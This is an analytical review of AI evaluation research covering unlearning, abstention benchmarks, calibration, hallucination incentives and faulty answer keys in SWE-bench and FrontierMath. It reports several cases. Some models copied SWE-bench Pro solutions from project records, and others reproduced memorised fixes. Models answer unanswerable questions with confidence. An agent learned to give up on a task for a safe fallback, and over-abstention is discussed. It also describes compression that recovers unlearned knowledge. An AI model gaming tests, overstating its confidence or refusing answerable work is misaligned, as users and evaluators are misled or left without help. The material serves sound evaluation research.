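The unlearning method NPO cut the model's accuracy by almost three quarters on direct questions but by only about a quarter on questions that required reasoning backwards. Earlier benchmarks would have missed this difference because they used mostly direct questions and chains. No question pattern was hardest for every method. A negative score means that the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning than before.

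However, a right answer to an indirect question doesn't always show that the fact leaked. There are few continents, and a model that had never learned Louis Joseph's nationality could guess Europe from his name. If a question lists the possible answers and rules out all but one, the model can answer by logic alone. Comparison with a model retrained without these facts would show how often this happens, but Qian and colleagues have no such model, and the models they tested learned most of these facts in pretraining. The differences between columns are therefore weaker evidence of leakage than they look, although guessing can't easily explain why a single method does so much better on one pattern than a model-wide loss of ability would suggest.

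Qian and colleagues also tried to recover the answers that unlearning had removed. Compressing the Llama model restored 82.3% of the answers to direct questions that NPO had removed and 39.0% of those that the task vector had removed. It restored only 4.0% after PALU, a method that makes the model's predictions more uncertain at the start of an answer. However, PALU also halved the model's score on a test of general reasoning. Across all models and methods, compression restored a larger share of multi-step answers than of direct ones in 14 of 18 comparisons, often by only a few points.

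### Matching a retrained model or resisting recovery

These tests serve two standards for successful unlearning. One requires the result to be indistinguishable from a model trained without the data, and the other requires that nobody can get the knowledge back. Dorna and colleagues' comparison of methods on TOFU shows how much the two standards can differ. In the table, a high forgetting score means that little knowledge remains, and a high privacy score means that membership inference gives the same results as on the retain model.

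| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained data | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

The last method removed the most knowledge but scored worst on privacy, because it made the true answers so unlikely that the model no longer resembled one that had never seen them. SimNPO ranks first when the overall score includes privacy, and gradient ascent with training on retained data ranks first when it doesn't.

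Matching a model retrained without the person's data suits a privacy request better, because someone who asks a company to delete their data wants to be in the position of a person whose data it never used. The match has to survive compression, since the company or a customer may well compress the model for ordinary use. If the person's address reappears when the model is compressed to 4 bits, it was not deleted. Relearning matters less as a threat here because anyone who can train the model on the address already has it, but it is still a useful way to detect leftover information. Whether a technical match satisfies the law is a separate question.

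A developer who claims that a model can't provide hazardous help must show that the removed knowledge resists recovery; whether anyone can detect the removal doesn't matter. A model retrained without the hazardous material isn't necessarily safe, because it might infer that material from its remaining knowledge or learn it quickly from a few documents. The developer should therefore report what the model can do after serious attempts at recovery, and compare the result with a fixed limit on harmful ability, not only with a retrained model. The developer should also state which recovery methods were tried, since a model that resisted three may still fail against a fourth, and what access they assumed. People who download a model's weights can compress and retrain it as they like, while users of a hosted service usually can't.

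## AbstentionBench: recognising questions that cannot be answered

A model should say that it doesn't know if it has never learned a fact or has properly forgotten it, or if the question leaves out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model that assumes a typical weight could get the dose badly wrong, whereas asking for the weight takes only a few seconds of the owner's time.

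A model abstains when it gives no definite answer. This differs from detecting an unusual input and from reporting uncertainty. A simple detector of OOD inputs gives each input a score, such as the probability that the model assigns to the text, and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more unusual inputs but also causes more false alarms. Reporting uncertainty means attaching a confidence to an answer, as in "probably Lisbon, about 60%". Yang and colleagues also separate detection from confidence in their survey of foundation models, discussing OOD detection under distribution shift and confidence under uncertainty.

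An unusual question can be easy, and an ordinary-looking one can be impossible.

| Question | Unusual text? | Who could answer it? | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple sum written backwards | Yes | Anyone who can decode it | The answer |
| How many bolts something takes, with no further details | No | Nobody | A request for the details |
| The birthday of a little-known person | No | Someone with the right records | "I don't know" |

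A detector would flag only the backwards sum, which the model should solve. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) distinguishes the other two cases: questions that are inherently unanswerable and questions that a particular model would get wrong. AbstentionBench mostly tests the unanswerable kind.

### Six reasons not to answer

Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17 in which at least some questions should be met with abstention. They made three more from GSM8K, the science test GPQA and the mathematics part of MMLU, a general knowledge test. For each suitable problem, they kept the original and added a copy containing only the final question. By their count, the benchmark has over 35,000 unanswerable questions, which they group into six scenarios. It also includes answerable questions for comparison.

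| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics |
| False premise | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* |
| Stale information | The current audience score of a television series |
| Subjective | Who the most innovative inventor of today is |
| Underspecified context | Which of two students wants to study science, when the text only names them |
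| Underspecified intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament, with no team named |

A model gets credit if it says "I don't know", asks for the missing detail, corrects the false premise or adds suitable caveats.

Let *a* be the number of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, *b* the number of unanswerable questions that it answers, and *c* the number of answerable questions on which it abstains. Then

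$$\text{recall} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{a}{a+c}$$

If a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and 5 of 100 answerable ones, its recall is 60% and its precision is 92%. A model that abstains on all 200 questions has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%.

Most models had a precision close to 100% on most of the datasets, so Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall. But precision depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If only 50 of the 1,000 questions a service receives are unanswerable, the model in the example would abstain on 30 of the 50 and on about 48 of the 950 answerable ones, so its precision would be about 39%. High precision on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that users will rarely get a needless refusal.

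### Training for reasoning

The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now of historical interest. The table shows eight of them, including two pairs in which the second model is the first with further training in reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1-32B (made from Qwen2.5-32B) | 80% | 43% |
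| Llama-3.3-70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (made from Llama-3.3-70B) | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 74% | 68% |

Reasoning training raised accuracy in both pairs but lowered recall by 28 and 20 points. The 24% drop in the paper's abstract is the average of these two, so it is in percentage points. In relative terms, the two models lost about 35% of their recall. Model size made almost no difference. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters did only two points better than the one with 8 billion.

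In one printed example, s1.1 was asked how many bolts "it" takes, treated the question as being about the Golden Gate Bridge, and answered 1,000,000. Another problem describes a man who travels partly by train and partly by car, but omits the total distance. His trip takes half an hour longer when he covers 200 km less by train and 200 km more by car. The model answered that the train goes at 80 km/h and the car at 100 km/h. At those speeds the change would save him half an hour, so the answer is wrong whatever the total distance.

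The general claim that reasoning training harms abstention rests mainly on these two pairs. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored close to GPT-4o, but people outside the company don't know how the two are related. The Tülu 3 models allow a narrower test, because their developers released a version from each stage of training. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers lowered recall from 53% to 51% in the smaller model and from 67% to 66% in the larger one, so this kind of reward doesn't always harm abstention much.

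The test procedure may also have contributed. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped the two reasoning models after 4,000 tokens of thought and added the words "Final Answer" to make them conclude, which could push a model towards a definite reply. In one printed example, the chain of thought breaks off in the middle of a calculation. The limit can't be the full explanation, because the DeepSeek model usually finished well within it on two of the mathematics datasets and still abstained less often than Llama, though the added words might have influenced it there too.

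Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) later avoided this problem in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They let models from six families write freely for up to 10,000 tokens and warned them that information might be missing. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. The gap between the two skills was clearly larger after reasoning training. Some of that difference may come from better answers, but the pattern supports the earlier finding.

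### Noticing a gap and saying so

Reasoning models often detect that information is missing. Given a question about a sliding ladder with the ladder's length removed, s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing, tried various lengths, and then chose one of the four options. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the chains of thought than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

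Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models needed at most about a quarter of their chain of thought to identify the missing information. They also gave 24 of the questions to people. The 83 participants whose results they analysed spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The participants abstained more reliably than the models, but they had seen examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", which is easier than abstaining unprompted in a free reply.

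### How far to trust the judge

Because a model can abstain in many ways, Kirichenko and colleagues used another model, Llama-3.1-8B, to judge whether each reply was an abstention. To check its judgements, they labelled 300 replies themselves, using half to refine the method and half to test it. The model's judgements matched their labels on 88% of the 150 test replies, though with a sample that size the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower.

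All 300 replies came from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, which are not reasoning models, and none came from the mathematics and science datasets. The check is therefore weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on the replies behind the paper's main finding. If the judge made the same kinds of error on every model, those errors would make the differences between models look smaller. They could create a false difference only if the judge misread replies from reasoning models more often, which nobody has ruled out.

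The judge's instructions also include the reference label for whether the question calls for abstention, with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge that relied on the label anyway would count too many abstentions on unanswerable questions and too few on answerable ones, which would inflate both recall and precision. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses nearly the same instructions without the label, which is safer.

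### Calibration

A model that reports its confidence lets the user decide whether to rely on an answer, provided that the numbers mean something. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts *N* answers into groups by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with its accuracy:

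$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

where *n_m* is the number of answers in group *m*. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 60 right. There is only one group, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. If the model gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and again gets 60 right, the second group has no error and the ECE falls to 0.15, though the first group is as overconfident as before.

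An average can hide poor calibration on unfamiliar questions completely. Suppose a model gives every answer with 90% confidence.

| Questions | Number | Right | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 846 | 94% | 0.04 |
| OOD | 100 | 54 | 54% | 0.36 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0.00 |

The model is slightly underconfident on familiar questions and severely overconfident on out-of-distribution ones, and the two errors cancel out in the overall figure. That figure would badly mislead a user who asks mostly unfamiliar questions.

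One way to train a model to report its confidence honestly is to penalise the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, claiming 90% costs 0.33 on average, while claiming 60% costs 0.24.

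### When a guess pays

Most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know". If wrong answers also earn nothing, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mainly by OpenAI researchers, argue that this incentive is why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument.

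If a wrong answer costs one point and abstaining costs nothing, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

so guessing pays only when *p* is above 50%. To set the break-even point at some other confidence *t*, the penalty has to be *t*/(1 − *t*). This gives 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, but that corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the threshold in the instructions, so that a model knows how cautious to be.

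They trace the falsehoods themselves to pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their proof assumes a limited form of calibration, which pretraining tends to produce. OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that such errors aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain.

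The mathematics of guessing is sound for an ideal test-taker, but it doesn't show how much benchmark scores contribute to real models' false statements. The small losses in the Tülu models suggest that the effect of right-or-wrong rewards varies. New penalties would also do little for a model that misjudges its own chances. The model that is right 60% of the time at 90% confidence would keep answering under a 75% threshold and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also doesn't cover questions whose ambiguity is invisible in the prompt, such as one about "phones" from a user who means landlines.

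An accuracy score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. In a result from April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 57% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, with a hallucination rate of nearly 90%, according to the news site Live in the Future. That rate must refer to the 43% of questions the model didn't get right, which means it gave about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that gave the same right answers and abstained on everything else would also score 57%. If each wrong answer lost a point, that model would still score 57, but GPT-5.5 would score about 19.

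Robots face the same problem when an instruction doesn't fit the scene. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading vision-language models on 6,069 pairs of pictures and instructions. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object in the instruction was missing, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object. More reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 abstain less often, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues found no consistent effect in o1.

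### The cost of holding back

A reward for abstaining can also make a model give up too easily. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, *c* (between 0 and 1) for a safe fallback, and 0 for an error. Subtracting *c* from each reward and dividing by 1 − *c* gives 1 for success, 0 for a fallback and −*c*/(1 − *c*) for an error, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with *t* = *c*.

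In a maze with a safe square near the start, ordinary reinforcement learning with *c* = 0.4 soon produced an agent that always went to the safe square. An agent that rarely solves the maze does better by playing safe, but once it stops trying, it gets almost no signal that could teach it to solve the maze. With *c* = 0.1, it stopped using the safe square instead. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity:

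$$(1-c)\log p_{\text{success}} + c\,\log(1 - p_{\text{error}})$$

As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the pressure to keep solving problems doesn't fade away.

They used this method to train small Qwen3 models to answer mathematics problems or say "I don't know". Compared with training on right-or-wrong rewards, the most cautious setting cut the error rate on AIME problems from 79.1% to 8.9% and the success rate by 3.1 points. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses one, that is a gain of about 67 points per 100 problems. But training on right-or-wrong rewards gave at most 20.9% right answers, so the cautious setting lost at least 15% of them, and it abstained on at least 73% of the problems. That may suit someone who can't check the answers, but a student who can might prefer the guesses.

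Tsvilodub and colleagues tried another reward, which penalises a model for continuing to reason after it has established whether information is missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average and chains of thought became 44% shorter, while the models largely kept their ability to answer. However, the training questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable, came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of question.

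*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a Qwen model on questions with pictures, distinguishes two failures: under-abstention, which is answering unanswerable questions, and over-abstention, which is declining answerable ones. A simple way to report both is to give the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers and the share of answerable questions that it declines. Unlike precision, neither figure changes merely because a test contains more questions of one kind.

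## SWE-bench and FrontierMath: errors in the tests themselves

The share of unanswerable questions that a model answers means little if the test's labels are wrong about which questions have answers. SQuAD2.0, an older reading test, includes questions that the accompanying passage should not answer. A crowd worker wrote one of them by changing "is" to "isn't" in an existing question, which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives this example from a search for errors in 15 well-known tests. The question is nonsense, so a model's reply to it is poor evidence of whether the model abstains when it should.

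An answer key can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, and such errors matter more as models improve. If 5% of a test's questions are faulty, they could account for at most a tenth of the failures of a model that scores 50%, but all the failures of one that scores 95%.

Suppose a test has 2,000 questions, and 100 of them (5%) are worded so badly that several answers are defensible, but the answer key lists only one. Model A answers 96% of the other 1,900 questions correctly, and Model B answers 99% of them correctly.

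| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 1,900 sound questions | 1,824 | 1,881 |
| Answers that match the key on the 100 faulty questions | 76 | 19 |
| Total | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Score | 95% | 95% |

A and B score the same, but A makes four times as many real mistakes. A might match the faulty key more often because it saw the test in training. A would score 91.2% if it never matched the faulty key and 96.2% if it always did. For B, the range is about 94.1% to 99.1%. Any score between 94.1% and 96.2% could therefore come from either model.

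### Platinum benchmarks

Researchers often stop using a test once models score 90 to 95%, because they assume that most of the remaining failures come from errors in the answer key. To check this, Vendrow and colleagues gave the questions from such tests to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answers in the key and removed badly written questions. They call the revised tests "platinum" benchmarks, on which a fully reliable model should score 100%.

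The table shows three of the tests. SVAMP, like GSM8K, contains school arithmetic problems, and the Winograd test asks what a pronoun refers to.

| Test | Questions examined | Faulty questions | Average failures per model, before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Faulty questions caused about three quarters of the failures on SVAMP, half of those on GSM8K and a tenth of those on the Winograd test. The paper's introduction gives GSM8K's error rate as 5%, but 27 faulty questions out of 300 is 9%. Cleaning GSM8K removed only about five of the average model's failures, so that model must have matched the original key on most of the 27 faulty questions, which makes the hypothetical Model A fairly plausible.

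Every model that Vendrow and colleagues tested still got at least one of the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that 4,422 pupils need 737 six-seat buses, then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that there can't be a fraction of a bus. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first more than 85% of the time. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

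Some of the cleaned tests have only about 100 questions, so even a perfect score is limited evidence of a model's reliability. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting all 100 right, and one that is right 96% of the time has about a 2% chance.

### Software tests that reject correct code

Each problem in SWE-bench comes from a bug report or request on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The answer key is a set of hidden tests, mostly written by the project's own developers, that run on the changed code. Some of these tests check the fix, the rest check that nothing else has broken, and the model has to pass all of them.

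SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and rejected most. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, June 2025) estimated that 5 to 10% of the 500 were still faulty. Brand and Denain had looked at 40 problems that none of the five leading systems could solve and judged 14 invalid.

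OpenAI's own audit found more. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, covers 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests require details that the report never mentions. One set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
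- In 26, the tests check for extra features. One report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others.
- The other seven have miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI's summary describes all 82 as having tests that reject correct solutions, although the miscellaneous group may not fit that description exactly.

The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full set of 500. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the full set because the auditors chose problems that a model often failed, and tests that reject correct code cause such failures. These tests should be much rarer among the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. But 82 is a minimum, because o3 could have passed some faulty tests if it had memorized the original fix.

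The audit also provides little evidence about the opposite error, tests that accept bad code, because these would mostly be found among the problems that models pass. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review AI-written code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and they would have rejected many of the changes. Maintainers can reject working code for its style, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the code was wrong.

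Epoch AI published Brand and Denain's review. Its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still quotes the review's estimate of 5 to 10%.

### Solutions remembered from training

A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, but the gap may understate the room for improvement because some models were passing faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't specify. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

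To look for more evidence of this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their solutions. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini gave details of the report and the fix when given only the problem's identification number.

The printed example for GPT-5.2 is less conclusive. Its prompt included a hint that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, from which a good programmer could guess most of the fix. But the model also added a check for a missing password, which was in the original fix but not in the hint. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

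These examples show that all three models were trained on some of the problems, as CLIP was probably trained on some of its test images. OpenAI does not say how many problems each model had memorized, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores. Exposure also helps a model pass faulty tests, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests require.

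### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

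An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed twice. Software agents investigated each task under a researcher's supervision, which led to a count of 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers examined each task, and their reviews led to a count of 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so both counts leave out any faults it missed.

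Again, models can pass some broken tasks. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, as the engineers counted, it must have passed at least 105.

Some of these passes were probably undeserved. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69, was that the tests checked too little and could pass incomplete code. That is too few to explain all 105. Some models may also have found the answers in the projects' records of past changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from those records. Epoch AI deletes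 the later records before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

The 30% is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company has an interest in the result because a faulty test makes its models' failures look less serious. But it also had to withdraw its advice after five months, and the earlier audit found fault with a test OpenAI had helped create. An independent team could resolve whether the estimate is right by reviewing a random sample drawn from all 731 tasks.

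### FrontierMath

Tests that experts write from scratch can have just as many errors. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released a corrected version on 12 June. The counts below come from the list of changes in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

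| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (the hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

An error in a test can penalise a good answer. In an earlier correction, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that a public sample problem was misstated and that several models had correctly solved it as printed.

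The June correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's posts as summarised in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores were therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do.

### Checking only the failures

Auditors save time by checking only the questions a model failed, but their corrections can then only raise its score. Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100, with five correct answers marked wrong and five wrong answers marked correct. Checking only the failures raises the score to 85, while checking every answer leaves it at 80.

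Ansari, Sun and colleagues took this shortcut for four of the six physics tests they audited in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). For these four, physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. One of the tests is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions written by experts. The physicists cut it from 202 questions to 116.

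| GPT-5.6-Sol | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 202 | 116 |
| Average accuracy | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| Average number of questions solved | 95.5 | 91.2 |

The model's accuracy rose after the audit because 86 questions were removed from the test, not because it solved more questions. If those questions were faulty, removing them was right, and 78.7% is the fairer figure. But any faulty questions that the model had passed are still in the test.

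Using one model's failures to select questions also affects comparisons, as it did in CounterAnimal, but in the opposite direction. Removing questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed helps that model most. Its lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on this test grew from 0.3 points to 3.0, and at least some of that increase may come from the selection.

Vendrow and colleagues reduced this problem by inspecting every question that at least one of several models failed. They still missed questions where every model's answer matched an incorrect answer key, so their error counts are minimums too. Checking a random sample of the questions that all models passed would give an estimate of how many errors such an audit misses.

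### Remedies and their costs

Expert review is the most obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of work and doesn't catch everything. Three engineers reviewed each of the 1,699 problems considered for SWE-bench Verified, about 5,100 reviews in total, and at least 82 faulty problems still got through. The audit that found them took at least 828 more reviews. Reviewers also introduce errors. Vendrow and colleagues found that an expert correcting the MMLU test had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

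Sometimes experts can't agree on a right answer. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) corrected a test that asks which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Three lexicographers reviewed the items that a group of models had flagged as doubtful, and two of the three votes settled each case. This changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The best model then scored 95.6%, and the differences between the top three model families were not statistically significant. On the hard items, the lexicographers' agreement was only 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both their agreement and the models' accuracy rose when Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings. The merged test is fairer but no longer measures the finer distinctions.

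Another remedy is to accept several answers. One reading test accepted "Salma Hayek Pinault" but not "Salma Hayek". In PHYBench, one of the physics tests, the automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same number. Across the three physics tests drawn from public sources, Ansari and colleagues attribute 148 of the 152 failures they audited to the key or the grader, and four to the model. But someone has to list the acceptable answers, or a program has to recognise them, and a looser grader will also accept more wrong answers. Likewise, it is easy to loosen a programming test so that it accepts any function name, but the test still has to reject code that doesn't work.

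Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a model to learn them in training. FrontierMath has only 12 public problems, but its secrecy depends partly on trusting OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. *Thinking Machines*, a 2025 review of mathematical reasoning in language models, notes that only a verbal agreement barred the company from training on the problems.

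Keeping the answers secret also hides errors from people who might report them. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers for CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, so their physicists worked out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol officially scored 32.3% on 70 problems. With the new answers and a different grading procedure, it scored 82.6% on the 56 problems the physicists covered, before they repaired any questions. If it had failed the other 14, it would still have scored 66% on all 70. Most of the gap must therefore come from how the two groups ran and graded the test, but outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from the official key.

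A compromise is to publish a random sample of the secret questions and replace them with new ones. If Epoch AI had published 50 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems, about 21 would have contained errors, and mathematicians would probably have noticed some of these before 2026.
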